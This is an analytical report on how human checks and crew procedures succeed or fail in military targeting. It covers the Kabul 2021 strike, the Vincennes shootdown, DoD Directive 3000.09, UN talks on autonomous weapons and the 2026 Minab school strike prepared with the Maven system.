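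A fixed rule might have helped more than greater courage from the airmen, who did ask questions and got an answer that seemed to settle the matter. Under such a rule, if the coordinates and the description disagreed, nobody would fire until someone had explained why. A junior crew member would then not have to judge whether a doubt was strong enough to challenge a commander. Another rule could have required headquarters to check the coordinates against the no-strike list before the first shot. A self-defence exception could defeat either rule unless commanders defined it narrowly.

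### Kabul, 2021

On August 29, 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Three days earlier a suicide bomber had killed 13 US service members and about 170 Afghans at the city's airport, and intelligence suggested that another attacker would use a white Toyota Corolla. The Americans followed such a car for about eight hours. Its driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an aid organisation. The people watching mistook the water containers in his car for explosives.

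The Air Force inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, reviewed the strike and reported that November that he had found no violation of the law. He blamed mistakes in carrying out the strike, communication breakdowns and confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new information as support for what one already believes. Once the team had decided that the driver was a bomber, they saw his ordinary errands as preparations for an attack. The video showed a child at the scene about two minutes before launch, but in Said's view, an observer would have noticed the child only by looking for one. CNN reported that the CIA sent a warning about civilians, but only seconds before the missile hit.

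Requiring more agreement might not have saved the family, because everyone in the strike cell shared the same suspicion. Said recommended a "red team" to challenge the identification of the target. Its members could have asked what an innocent driver would have done differently that day, or looked for evidence that the containers held water. An objection from a red team is also less awkward than one from an ordinary crew member, because the commander expects it.

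Like any second checker, a red team needs its own sources, and it needs a way to delay the strike until somebody has answered its objections. If the commander consults it only at the last moment, when the missile is ready and a targeted car is about to leave, he or she will be tempted to treat it as a formality. The Pentagon's 2022 plan for reducing civilian harm adopted the idea of red teams, but neither the plan nor Said's review tested how many mistaken strikes they prevent or how many justified ones they delay.

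A red team would probably be more useful when analysts follow a car for eight hours than when a missile will arrive in one minute. An air-defence unit could still use a red team beforehand to question the weapons control status, the routes for returning aircraft and what the crew should do if IFF fails.

### What the Pentagon's directive requires

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 leaves most choices about who may order or stop fire to commanders. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but Just Security notes that the phrase has no agreed definition. In 2016 American diplomats told the United Nations that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the circumstances. The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that a person may assess the surroundings and decide to deploy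 a weapon that then operates by itself, since the directive doesn't require manual control or a human in the loop.

The directive is more specific about training and stopping a weapon. Each military service must certify that operators have learned what the system can do and how to use it within the law and the rules of engagement. It must also review its training periodically so that operators and commanders understand the system's limits in realistic conditions, including what an enemy might do to it. Controls must show the system's status and give trained operators clear procedures for switching functions on and off. If a weapon can't complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must end the attack or get more input from an operator. Systems that use AI must also have a way to be disengaged or deactivated if they behave in unintended ways.

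None of this is a rule about crews. The directive defines an operator as a single person. It does not require a second person to check a target, nor does it require separate data for that check or a right to object. The closest provision makes a senior official responsible for policy on the "collective training programs of military units and staffs", but the certification requirement concerns operators. A service could apparently meet that requirement with people who had each passed a course but never worked together.

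The directive is also hard to apply to human misidentification. Its purpose is to reduce failures, including those caused by human error, that could lead to "unintended engagements", meaning force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. But the missile in Kabul hit the car its operators had selected, so the strike was unintended only in that they were wrong about who was in it.

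The January 2023 text is the latest revision listed in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, and the Pentagon has not published the replacement that was due in September 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered a replacement that respects "the chain of command and operational authorities", but the memorandum does not mention human judgment. It also prohibits any company from having the ability to disable an AI system that the armed forces depend on, or to prevent its use.

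Congress may write the current wording into law. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would require personnel to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. If the bill passed, the Pentagon could no longer drop the requirement by rewriting its own directive, though the phrase would remain vague. By contrast, NDTV quotes a warning in the unpublished targeting guidance of April 2026 that the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems".

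People also don't always follow written policy. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four of the ten said their project's requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once it was in use. A crew can't easily question a system's output if nobody tracks how often it is wrong. However, ten officials are a small sample, some of the projects were at an early stage, and the principles are separate from the directive.

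Units may have to work out the missing detail themselves. The Cove, an Australian Army website, offers five draft procedures for units that use AI in targeting, because formal doctrine does not yet include them.

### The talks in Geneva

The United Nations discusses autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The treaty's review conference in Geneva ended early on November 21, 2026, without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that governments instead gave a group of experts two years to develop an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be binding.

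More than 100 countries wanted a treaty, but the convention works by consensus, so a few countries can block one. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on the Guardian and the Associated Press, says Russia drew out the negotiations to obstruct tighter limits and the United States did not support binding rules either. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called the result a missed opportunity.

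The experts had already agreed on elements of a possible instrument, without deciding its legal status. Accounts from around the conference describe these elements and campaigners' demands in terms of human control, but do not mention how several people should share it. The earlier UN guiding principles, which the convention's members endorsed in 2019, come a little closer because they call for a "responsible chain of human command and control". A chain of command establishes who answers to whom, but not whether an analyst who sees a child can reach the person about to fire, or what happens when two crew members disagree.

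Most states at the talks are concerned with weapons that select targets themselves, so they understandably began by asking whether any person is in control. But many such weapons will have a crew, and a rule that requires "a human" to approve or supervise an attack would treat an isolated lieutenant with one screen the same as a team with several independent sources of information.

### Rules about control or rules about results

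Campaigners want the rules to require human control. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition, wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people or that humans can't meaningfully control, and restrictions on the rest, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Human Rights Watch warns in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) that without such rules it will become harder to hold anyone accountable for unlawful killings.

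*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) also makes a safety argument. The damage a failing system can do depends on how dangerous its task is and how long it runs before someone corrects it. With a semi-autonomous weapon, a person can stop after the first mistake. A supervised autonomous weapon keeps firing while its operator works out what is wrong. If it fires every five seconds and the operator needs 20 seconds to react, it will fire about four times before it is stopped. A weapon that nobody can reach may keep firing until it runs out of ammunition, and others with the same software may fail in the same way at the same time.

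CNA argues that the talks focus too much on the person at the trigger. Misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties that US forces inflicted in Afghanistan, even though people were making the decisions. In Iraq in 2003, friendly fire accounted for 19 of 109 US casualties. CNA therefore wants rules that aim to reduce wrongful attacks by using every available safeguard. It calls this combination of safeguards a "safety net", with human judgment spread across the planning, testing and use of a weapon.

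The shootdown of Nathan White's F/A-18 is one of its examples. An E-3 radar aircraft had tracked White and the other pilot and reported them as friendly, but nobody matched the E-3's track with Patriot's. Commanders had not set up corridors for aircraft returning to base, and the battery did not check its decision with a higher headquarters that might have known more. Taking any of these steps might have saved White, even if nobody at the console had been more alert.

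CNA's best evidence comes from Afghanistan after 2009. Commanders there began to study what normal civilian life looked like in an area before an operation, and to place troops where they would be less likely to need artillery or air strikes. Soldiers then had fewer decisions to make under fire. Civilian casualties from international forces fell, with no apparent loss of military effectiveness. However, several policies changed together and there was no comparison group, so it is unclear how much each measure contributed.

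An earlier study that CNA cites also gives reason not to judge safety by the weapon alone. In Afghanistan, drones caused civilian casualty incidents at ten times the rate of crewed aircraft, despite their good cameras and precise missiles. The study attributed the higher rate to a complicated command structure and poor information sharing. The figure comes from one period of one war, but the explanation fits what happened in Uruzgan.

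Kunduz and Kabul support CNA's view that a human decision at the end is not enough. Uruzgan also supports Scharre, because the helicopter pilots limited the harm by stopping after the safeguards before the attack had failed. The two positions overlap, since CNA does not want to remove human judgment and the ICRC, which favours binding limits, also wants control during a weapon's development and activation.

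CNA and campaigners disagree about whether good safeguards elsewhere could justify giving up the last human decision. CNA is open to this where civilians are rare or easy to tell apart from targets, as under water or in air defence, if autonomous weapons make fewer mistakes than people do. Campaigners would rule it out for any weapon that targets people, whatever its record. A rule about control is also easier to check, because inspectors can examine a weapon's controls and a crew's procedures before a war. They can tell whether a country followed a rule about results only after an attack, and often only with information from the country that fired.

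To make the comparison CNA proposes, armed forces would have to count wrongful and correct attacks by both kinds of weapon in similar conditions. A whole campaign may provide few cases, as Patriot's 11 engagements in 2003 show. CNA expects fewer mistaken attacks in air defence than in harder settings, but acknowledges that a risk of fratricide remains. Even in air defence, then, armed forces would need these figures before giving up the last human decision.

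## How much checking fits into the time available?

A weapons crew can check a target only after its radar detects the object and before the crew must fire. Suppose a missile flies towards a ship at 300 metres per second and the ship's radar detects it at 30 kilometres, so it will arrive in 100 seconds. The computer takes 15 seconds to form a track, and the crew must start the defence at least 45 seconds before impact for it to work. If a spoken challenge and its answer take 10 seconds, the crew can fit four of these exchanges into the remaining 40 seconds.

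The general calculation is:

number of challenges = (range ÷ speed − tracking time − defence time) ÷ time per challenge

The time left for checking shrinks quickly as detection range falls, because tracking and defence take 60 seconds however late the warning comes. If the radar detects the missile at 24 kilometres, the crew has 20 seconds left for checking, enough for two challenges. At 20 kilometres it has less than seven seconds, which isn't enough for one.

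Physics sets some of these figures. The curve of the earth hides a missile flying a few metres above the sea until it is about 25 kilometres from a ship, depending on the height of the radar. Other figures, such as how long a challenge takes or how close to an enemy coast the captain sails, depend on people.

When a Patriot missile system is in automatic mode, its operator has about 15 seconds to veto the computer's decision (Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*), which is enough time for one challenge. In 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes had about seven minutes between detecting an Iranian airliner on radar and firing at it, but they still mistook it for a fighter.

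### Seven minutes over the Strait of Hormuz

On July 3, 1988, Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that civil and military aircraft shared. It was bound for Dubai with 290 people aboard and was 27 minutes late. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry, published as the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). His team could compare what the crew remembered with the ship's own data tapes:

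| Time (GMT) | Distance (nautical miles) | Recorded altitude (feet) | On board Vincennes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 | | Radar detects the aircraft |
| 06:48 | 44 | 2,500 | A sailor looks for it in the airline schedule |
| 06:50 | 34 | 6,200 | Crew members report an F-14 fighter; a gun jams and the ship turns hard |
| 06:51 | 28 | 7,000 | The captain tells headquarters he intends to fire at 20 miles; an officer suggests an airliner |
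| 06:52 | 20 | 10,000 | The captain holds fire |
| 06:53 | 15 | 11,000 | Reports that the aircraft is descending begin |
| 06:54 | 10 | 12,950 | The first missile leaves the ship |
| 06:54 | 8 | 13,500 | Missiles hit the airliner |

Everyone aboard the airliner died. It had climbed the whole way, stayed inside its air corridor, and transmitted a code in Mode III, the transponder mode that civil aircraft use.

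The crew first took the airliner for a fighter because they attributed a transponder reply to the wrong aircraft. The identification supervisor's device picked up replies only from around a chosen point, which the supervisor had to move by hand. The supervisor set the point on the airliner near the airport and left it there for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. The device then showed a reply in Mode II, a military mode, with a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. The reply probably came from a military aircraft on the ground, since atmospheric conditions that day carried radio signals unusually far.

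The main Aegis computer never recorded a Mode II reply from the airliner. Someone could have spotted the mismatch by comparing the two displays, but a Mode III reply alone would not have proved the plane was civilian, because military aircraft use that mode too.

The sailor checked the airline schedule but did not find the flight. In *The Fog of War*, Cox (2018) blames the darkness of the combat information center, a time-zone difference and the flight's late departure.

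The crew also broadcast about ten radio warnings. Nobody answered, and the captain took the silence as evidence of hostility. But some of the warnings addressed an "Iranian fighter" or an "Iranian F-14", so the airliner's pilot might not have realised they were for him even if he heard them. He was probably busy talking to air traffic controllers on other frequencies. The Navy later told the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) that only one transmission was unmistakable, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes case study*. Another ship, the frigate USS Sides, sent it 40 seconds before the launch.

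### Two words to the captain

One officer on Vincennes, identified in the case study as Lieutenant William Montford, noticed that the aircraft was slowly climbing. He jumped up and correctly warned Captain Will Rogers and the senior air-warfare officer of a "possible COMAIR", meaning commercial aircraft. Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge the remark, but nobody followed it up.

Montford spoke at least two minutes before the order to fire, which left time for a dozen ten-second challenges. Of the steps that airlines teach, he got as far as a probe. The next step, an alert, might have been "Captain, it's climbing, and fighters don't attack like that." Rogers could then have asked somebody to read out the altitude twice, a few seconds apart.

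Rogers had said he would fire when the aircraft reached the 20-mile point, but he let it pass and gained more than a minute before giving the order. The new information that reached him in that time was wrong. A petty officer, the tactical information coordinator, reported over the headset circuit that the aircraft was losing height, and was shouting by the end. The senior air-warfare officer passed this on to Rogers without looking at the console in front of him, which would have shown the aircraft climbing. The officer later said of the people reporting, "I had no reason to doubt them."

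About 20 to 30 seconds passed between the first of these reports to the captain and the decision to fire. That is enough time for two or three spoken challenges, or for one officer to glance at a number.

Three other sailors supported the report of a descent. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said it wasn't clear whether they had reached that conclusion independently. If they had heard it on the circuit first, their agreement added little evidence of a descent.

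The people best placed to check the report had other duties. The senior air-warfare officer was responsible for air defence across several ships and for reporting the air and surface battles to headquarters by radio. A less experienced officer had taken over his usual post as the ship's air warfare coordinator. Rogers had known of the aircraft for about three minutes and 40 seconds, but he was also watching the gunboats and could give it only part of his attention.

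### A different judgment on USS Sides

Sides was about 18 miles away and tracked the same aircraft. Its commanding officer, David Carlson, accepted that the aircraft might be an F-14 but judged it was not a threat. It was climbing and fairly slow, it gave off no fighter radar signals, and he knew of no case of an F-14 attacking a ship. Cox writes that Carlson took it for an airliner, but in his own account and in the investigation, Carlson called it only a "non-threat".

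Two of Carlson's crew told investigators that they had identified an airliner as a pilgrim flight at around 06:51 and had reported this to the tactical action officer, who did not recall hearing it. In the case study, Carlson says he learned of their identification only after the shootdown.

Carlson was astonished to hear Rogers announce that he would fire. He went through his reasons again, then began to doubt himself because Vincennes had a better radar and an intelligence team. "He must know something I don't know," he recalled thinking. He said nothing to Rogers. A second checker can also fail in this way, by examining the evidence carefully and reaching the right answer, then giving it up because the other crew has better equipment.

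The aircraft was heading almost straight for Vincennes but would pass Sides at a distance, and Sides wasn't fighting gunboats, so Carlson's calmer judgment doesn't prove that his crew would have done better in Rogers's place. It does show that the radar data available at the time supported the correct decision.

### Why did the crew believe the airliner was diving?

The official explanation is stress combined with expectation. Intelligence reports had warned of an attack around the July 4 holiday, Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and Iranian fighters had taken off during a naval battle in April. Over the previous month, US ships in the region had challenged aircraft 150 times, with 125 of those challenges going to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. Once the crew heard "F-14", they expected the aircraft to dive towards the ship. Two Navy medical specialists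 called this "scenario fulfillment", in which people unconsciously distort information to fit the story they already believe.

The explanation fits the petty officer's behaviour, but nobody could test it because the specialists arrived after the hearings had closed. Investigators also considered a simpler mistake. The distance to the aircraft was shrinking with every report, and somebody may have read out or understood a distance as an altitude.

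Crew members' memories made the reconstruction harder. Several remembered seeing an altitude of 7,800 feet, but the aircraft passed through that height 33 seconds after the missile hit it, as it fell into the sea.

Rogers offered another explanation, which Cox presents as fact. *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (Dotterway, 1992) supports it with a statistical comparison of the crew's recollections and the recorded data. Vincennes first tracked the airliner as number 4474, then switched to 4131, the number Sides had given it. The old number later appeared on a US Navy aircraft more than 100 miles away. If Rogers asked about 4474, an operator could have correctly answered that it was descending, but the answer would have described the Navy aircraft.

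The evidence is mixed. An operator on Vincennes did look at the distant aircraft for about five seconds. Its speed was 448 knots, close to the 445 or 450 that crew members remembered for the supposed fighter, whereas the airliner's recorded speed was about 380. But the investigation found no crossover of track numbers, and 4474 seems to have disappeared from the system before the final reports of a descent. According to the U.S. Naval Institute study, Rogers had also announced his intention to fire before the number reappeared. The confusion may have contributed to his last decision, but it can't explain his first one or the original F-14 label.

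The ship's displays make both explanations more plausible. The large screens in front of the captain showed an aircraft's position, course and speed, but not its current altitude. To tell whether it was climbing, somebody had to read a number on a small console and compare it with an earlier reading. One of the large screens also showed the 20-mile-wide air corridor as a single line. The airliner was only about three miles from the centre, but Rogers thought that distance was unusual for a commercial flight.

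Crowe recommended that designers consider adding the word "ascending" or "descending" to the large screens. The investigation found that Aegis worked as designed and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. But an accurate system is of limited use if a captain has to hear its most important reading from a frightened colleague.

Stress training like the kind TADMUS later developed would not have corrected a swapped track number, and a better altitude display would not have prompted anyone to follow up on Montford's remark.

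### Who used up the time?

Fogarty and his superiors focused on the few minutes before the launch. They concluded that Rogers had acted prudently given what he was told, and that Iran shared the blame for letting an airliner fly into a battle. The Naval Institute study instead examines why there was a battle under the flight path.

Vincennes had sped towards the gunboats for about half an hour, after one of them reportedly fired at its helicopter. The helicopter's pilot admitted under oath that he had flown closer to the boats than his orders allowed. Rogers asked for permission to fire at 06:39 and crossed into Iranian waters at about 06:40. Crowe testified in 1992 that the boats turned towards Vincennes only at 06:42, after Rogers had received permission. The airliner took off five minutes later, and when Vincennes launched its missiles, the ship was within a mile of the centre of the airliner's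 corridor.

If Rogers had moved more slowly or stayed further away, he might have had several more minutes, or no aircraft heading for him. The airliner covered about six miles a minute, so every extra 12 miles of distance would have given him about two more minutes. He could also have given the aircraft his full attention if he had not been fighting gunboats.

The study relies heavily on Carlson, who had criticised Vincennes publicly since 1989, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vincennes Too Aggressive in Downing Jet, Officer Writes*. But the ship's position and the times don't depend on his opinion, and Crowe later acknowledged that Vincennes had been in Iranian waters, though Rogers continued to deny it.

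The captain's earlier decisions explain why so much happened at once, but not why people misread an altitude. Investigators who start with the radar contact will find a crew short of time and recommend better displays and stress training. Starting half an hour earlier will also lead them to ask whether the captain needed to be there.

### Experiments on tempo and automated advice

The Vincennes crew had to divide their attention between several threats. A 2004 experiment by Cummings and Guerlain, summarised by Cummings and colleagues, tested how far operators can do this. Operators supervised 8, 12 or 16 simulated Tomahawk cruise missiles that they could redirect in flight. New targets appeared every four minutes in the slow version and every two minutes in the fast one. Each of the six combinations of missile count and speed had 13 or 14 results.

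Performance and situation awareness were significantly worse with 16 missiles than with 8 or 12, at both speeds. Automation had not removed the limit on the operators' attention, even though they were supervising the missiles rather than steering them. Studies of air traffic control found a similar decline beyond 16 aircraft. The number shouldn't be used as a staffing rule, because it depends on the task, the automation and the operator's experience, and because one track that doesn't make sense may take more attention than 12 missiles that fly as planned.

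Cummings and Bruni (2005) compared two displays for matching missiles to missions. One listed detailed information and did only simple filtering. The other used graphics and a search program that narrowed the options. In preliminary results, military users said the detailed display gave them too much work, but the graphical one lacked the detail they needed to understand the problem fully. An aid can therefore save time by leaving out information needed to check its advice.

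Another approach is to let the machine take over more of the work only when the operator is busy. Laboratory studies have found that this can improve performance and reduce workload. But if designers decide in advance when the machine will take over, it may do so at the wrong time in an unexpected situation. This approach also changes the system's mode when the operator is busiest, which could be dangerous if the crew loses track of modes, as the Patriot battalion did in 2003.

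Neither missile study measured how often hurried people accept a wrong recommendation, which is the most important question for mistaken attacks. Relying more on the computer under pressure can be sensible. Suppose its labels are right 95% of the time and a rushed operator's own judgment is right only 80% of the time. Always following the computer then produces fewer errors overall, but the operator accepts every error it makes. To do better, the crew needs a quick way to spot labels that are likely to be wrong, such as an alert when an object labeled a missile is flying at an airliner's speed.

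### Checks before the alarm

A crew that will have only seconds to check a target can do much of the work beforehand. Commanders can agree on safe corridors, altitudes and speeds, decide which mode the weapon will be in, and list the friendly and civilian flights due that day. During an attack, the crew then only has to compare the track with these criteria.

Fogarty suggested telling Iran that US ships would presume aircraft crossing the Gulf to or from Iran harmless only if they flew above 25,000 feet. General George Crist, who headed Central Command, rejected the message because ICAO was already dealing with such matters. The rule would have been quick to apply. But Flight 655 was making a short trip at an assigned altitude of 14,000 feet, so it would have failed the test unless the airline had changed its route. Such rules don't protect an innocent aircraft whose pilot hasn't heard of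 them or can't follow them in an emergency. They can also help an attacker, since Iranian and Iraqi military aircraft sometimes flew along civilian routes.

Teams can practice handling the exceptions beforehand. Fogarty recommended exercises in which some target drones would fly near simulated attackers, following flight patterns like those of airliners and transmitting civilian codes.

Agreed phrases shorten the remaining challenges. If "say altitude" always required two readings from the console, a captain could learn in a few seconds whether an aircraft was climbing. Crowe wanted a senior air-warfare officer to confirm important reports, especially those that change the tactical picture just before firing. Even a short phrase needs a free voice circuit, and the main one on Vincennes was so overloaded that the crew had to switch to another. A short phrase also won't show that two people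 are talking about different tracks unless they add a bearing or distance.

Fogarty also proposed a standard radio warning that would include the aircraft's transponder code, position, altitude, course and speed, so that its pilot could tell the warning was meant for him. Crist considered the existing revision adequate. Neither version would help a pilot who wasn't listening to the frequency used for the warning.

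### Checks after launch

A crew that can't finish checking in time may be able to fire and keep checking while the missile flies. Judging by how far the airliner travelled, the missiles from Vincennes took roughly 20 seconds to reach it. According to the case study, specialists on Sides recognised the civilian code at almost the moment of launch. Twenty seconds might have been enough for one call if they had had a direct circuit to the person controlling the missiles, and if that person could have destroyed or diverted them. Somebody on USS Gettysburg may have saved the second jet this way in 2024.

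Launching a missile and aborting it if doubts arise won't protect a misidentified target if the doubts come too late, the missile can't be recalled, or the people who could correct the mistake have no link to the ship. A crew may also fire more readily if they think they can change their minds. And if they abort against a real attacker, they may have no time for another shot.

When threats arrive too quickly for discussion, the crew can let the weapon fire automatically, but only at a narrow class of targets. Many warships carry a rapid-firing gun for missiles that have got past their other defences. The one working gun of this type on Vincennes was in automatic mode that morning with "hold fire" on, so a person still had to release it. The target class should be narrow enough that few harmless objects fit it. The Patriot criteria that the Tornado met in 2003 were too broad. Even a narrow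 class does not protect a friendly aircraft that happens to match it or that the sensors measure wrongly.

### Deadlines that people choose

Before skipping a check, commanders can ask what would happen if the crew took another ten seconds. In the missile example at the beginning, a crew that waited too long would lose the ship. The captain of the Vincennes, who believed he was facing a fighter, also had a real time limit in the last few miles of the aircraft's approach. He had no such limit when his ship approached the gunboats at high speed.

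Planned strikes usually leave more choice about how long to check. A headquarters attacking buildings, as in the 2026 campaign against Iran, largely sets its own pace, and spending ten more minutes checking one target may only mean fewer strikes that day. Some cases fall in between, such as when a car may drive away or when troops need immediate protection, as headquarters believed they did at Kunduz.

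## What happens to checking when software proposes the targets?

Software can propose targets much faster than people can check whether each one matches its records. Reviewers of a planned strike usually have more time per target than an air-defence crew, but they may have hundreds to review. On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, American missiles destroyed a primary school in Minab that a US database still listed as part of a naval base. Staff had prepared the target with an AI-enabled system called Maven, and the target had gone through several human reviews.

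### How Maven fills a target list

The Maven Smart System, made by the American data company Palantir, combines more than 150 data inputs for headquarters staff. These include satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and the military's own databases. The system grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme of the 2010s that used AI to find objects in drone footage.

Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) lists Maven's three core functions as proposing targets, matching weapons to them and assessing the damage after a strike. Military Times reports that Maven uses Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, to rank targets by importance and draft a legal justification for each strike. Defense One describes a smaller role for Claude, as an interface that helps people use Maven's other parts but does not recommend targets. If Maven drafts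 the justification, the military lawyer starts from a finished argument for the strike, like a nurse who is told the dose before checking it.

Maven is not a weapon, and Pentagon policy still requires people to select every target. Defense One relays a description of the targeting process by Shashank Joshi of The Economist, which has six steps. Only the second is mainly about finding out what a building is:

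| Step | What people do | Chance of noticing that a "base" is a school |
|---|---|---|
| Request | A commander asks for options | None, since nobody has picked a building yet |
| Intelligence | Analysts build a database of possible targets and a no-strike list | Good, if they look at recent evidence |
| Weapon choice | A specialist matches each target with a munition | Some, if the specialist uses a recent image |
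| Legal advice | A lawyer tells the commander what a strike could lead to | Small, unless the file mentions civilians |
| War plan | Planners turn the database into a plan | Small |
| Orders | Operations staff assign the strikes to units | Very small, since the unit mostly needs coordinates |

Maven speeds up several of these steps. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command (Centcom), the military headquarters for the Middle East, has said that AI lets his planners do hours or days of work in seconds. But the later steps, however fast the staff complete them, still depend on what the analysts recorded in the second step.

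### Minutes per target

The number of people who reviewed the Iran targets is not public. Suppose, purely as an assumption, that a headquarters has 20 reviewers and must handle 1,000 targets in 24 hours. US forces struck more than that on the first day in Iran. If nobody sleeps, the reviewers have 480 hours between them, or just under 29 minutes per target. The general calculation is:

minutes per check = 60 × reviewers × hours each works ÷ (targets × checks per target)

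If the reviewers work 12-hour shifts, the time per target falls to about 14 minutes. If two people check each target separately, each has about seven minutes. To give every target two separate half-hour checks, the headquarters would need 84 reviewers.

These averages are a rough guide. A radar station in the desert may need only a glance, which leaves more time for a building in a town. Reviewers can also start before the first day. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that they normally look over planned targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and that Centcom had compiled much of its list over decades. The pace also fell after the first day. *Why won’t the Pentagon say if it’s using AI* (theiceman) reports that the Pentagon's chief AI officer spoke of 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 342 a day. At that rate, the same 20 people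 on 12-hour shifts would have about 42 minutes for each target.

Faster preparation also makes verification look like the obvious step to shorten when a commander is in a hurry. Suppose staff once needed three hours to prepare a target and half an hour to verify it, so verification took 14% of the total time. If software cuts preparation to five minutes, the same half-hour check takes 86%.

Reports from Gaza describe much shorter reviews. The National's *AI at war in Iran* (2026) says that Israeli intelligence personnel sometimes spent 20 seconds verifying a target from Lavender, a system with information on thousands of Palestinians, before authorising a strike. At that pace, one person could approve 180 targets an hour. The 20-second figure comes from anonymous Israeli officers who told +972 Magazine in 2024 that they mostly checked whether the target was a man.

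The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. Both accounts could be partly true, since hurried staff may skip an examination that the rules require. Records of how long reviewers spent on each target and how many they rejected would help settle this, but they are not public.

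### The school at Minab

Two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school and its grounds on a Saturday morning, a school day in Iran. AP News (2026) reports that Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian harm, estimates that 157 to 168 people died and has identified 157 of them, including 123 children. Iranian state media reported 168 deaths, while The New York Times (2026) cited Iranian officials who said at least 175.

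The fullest account of the cause is a Bloomberg investigation from September, which the Los Angeles Times ran as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). It relies on anonymous officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry, who said the inquiry had been nearly complete for months. The Pentagon had not published it by late November 2026, so outsiders can't check the officials' account against the evidence.

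The United Nations' fact-finding mission on Iran reported in the same month that it had reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. It said that the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target. The White House rejected the finding. Some feasible checks were very simple. Military Times, citing Reuters, notes that the school had a website and was active on social media.

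### How the old label survived

The building once belonged to the neighbouring base of the Revolutionary Guard's navy. Between 2013 and 2016, a fence was built to separate it from the base, according to The New York Times' analysis of satellite images. The site also lost its watchtowers and gained three public entrances, blue and pink walls and a sports field marked out on the asphalt.

At least one American analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in 2019 in a digital tool that was not connected to the main targeting database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes that database, known as MIDB, as a system from the 1980s that still relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

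The analyst had therefore done what a second checker should do, but the warning, like the one about children at Uruzgan in 2010, never reached anyone who could act on it. Training people to speak up would not have fixed this. In a letter to the defense secretary, the Office of Senator Kaine (2026) asked what formal procedures analysts have for reporting concerns about a target and what review follows.

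Office of Senator Schiff (2026), another letter to the Pentagon, cites reports that the site came up for review several more times without anyone updating the database. But a former defence official says in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike* that a target may also stay in the database unexamined until someone considers a strike.

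Targeting staff reportedly used satellite images that were about seven years old and did not show the school. This is puzzling because commercial images from 2017 and 2018 already showed the new walls, the entrances and the playground. The military's images may have been older or less clear than reported, or people may have looked at a school and seen the base they expected. A newer image would fix the first problem but might not stop people from seeing what they expect.

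In February 2026 the Defense Intelligence Agency passed the site to Centcom with a code labelling it military, and officers there used the agency's data to set the coordinates. They were supposed to check old data against recent satellite imagery. But the White House wanted an overwhelming first day, and officials told Bloomberg that Maven cut hours of work on the target lists to several minutes.

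Critical databases also carried alerts that the intelligence on potential targets in Iran was badly out of date, but senior commanders bypassed them for "expediency", according to CNN's sources, quoted by KEYT. The messages included a warning that the intelligence "needed to be re-vetted", according to Pearls and Irritations' *US strike on Iranian school came after ‘bypassed warnings’*. If such an alert appeared on a large share of the list, it would not have singled out the school, but it would still have warned commanders that the list as a whole was unsafe to use without more work.

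Two further safeguards were weak or missing. American doctrine includes an optional step called target vetting, which checks whether the underlying intelligence is accurate. The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether anyone started it. Centcom's civilian-harm team, which could have mapped the surroundings and suggested less dangerous ways to attack, had shrunk from ten people to one under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Nobody from the team reviewed the site, partly because of the cuts and partly because planners had decided not to involve the team.

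The officials could not say whether a full team would have flagged the school. If its members had relied on the same database and the same outdated images, they might have missed it too. Wes Bryant, a former official, told AP News that the Pentagon's no-strike list was also out of date and that the cuts had stopped work on updating it.

The New Indian Express, retelling the Bloomberg account, reports that the reviewers who did see the target remained highly confident that it was military as it passed from analysts and imagery specialists to lawyers and commanders. This was a common-mode error. Each additional approval made the target look better verified, although none of the reviewers seems to have brought new evidence about the building.

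### Was Maven to blame?

Officials involved in the inquiry say that some Centcom personnel relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they would have expected this. If they did, they risked an error of omission, because they would take the lack of an alert as a sign that the data was sound.

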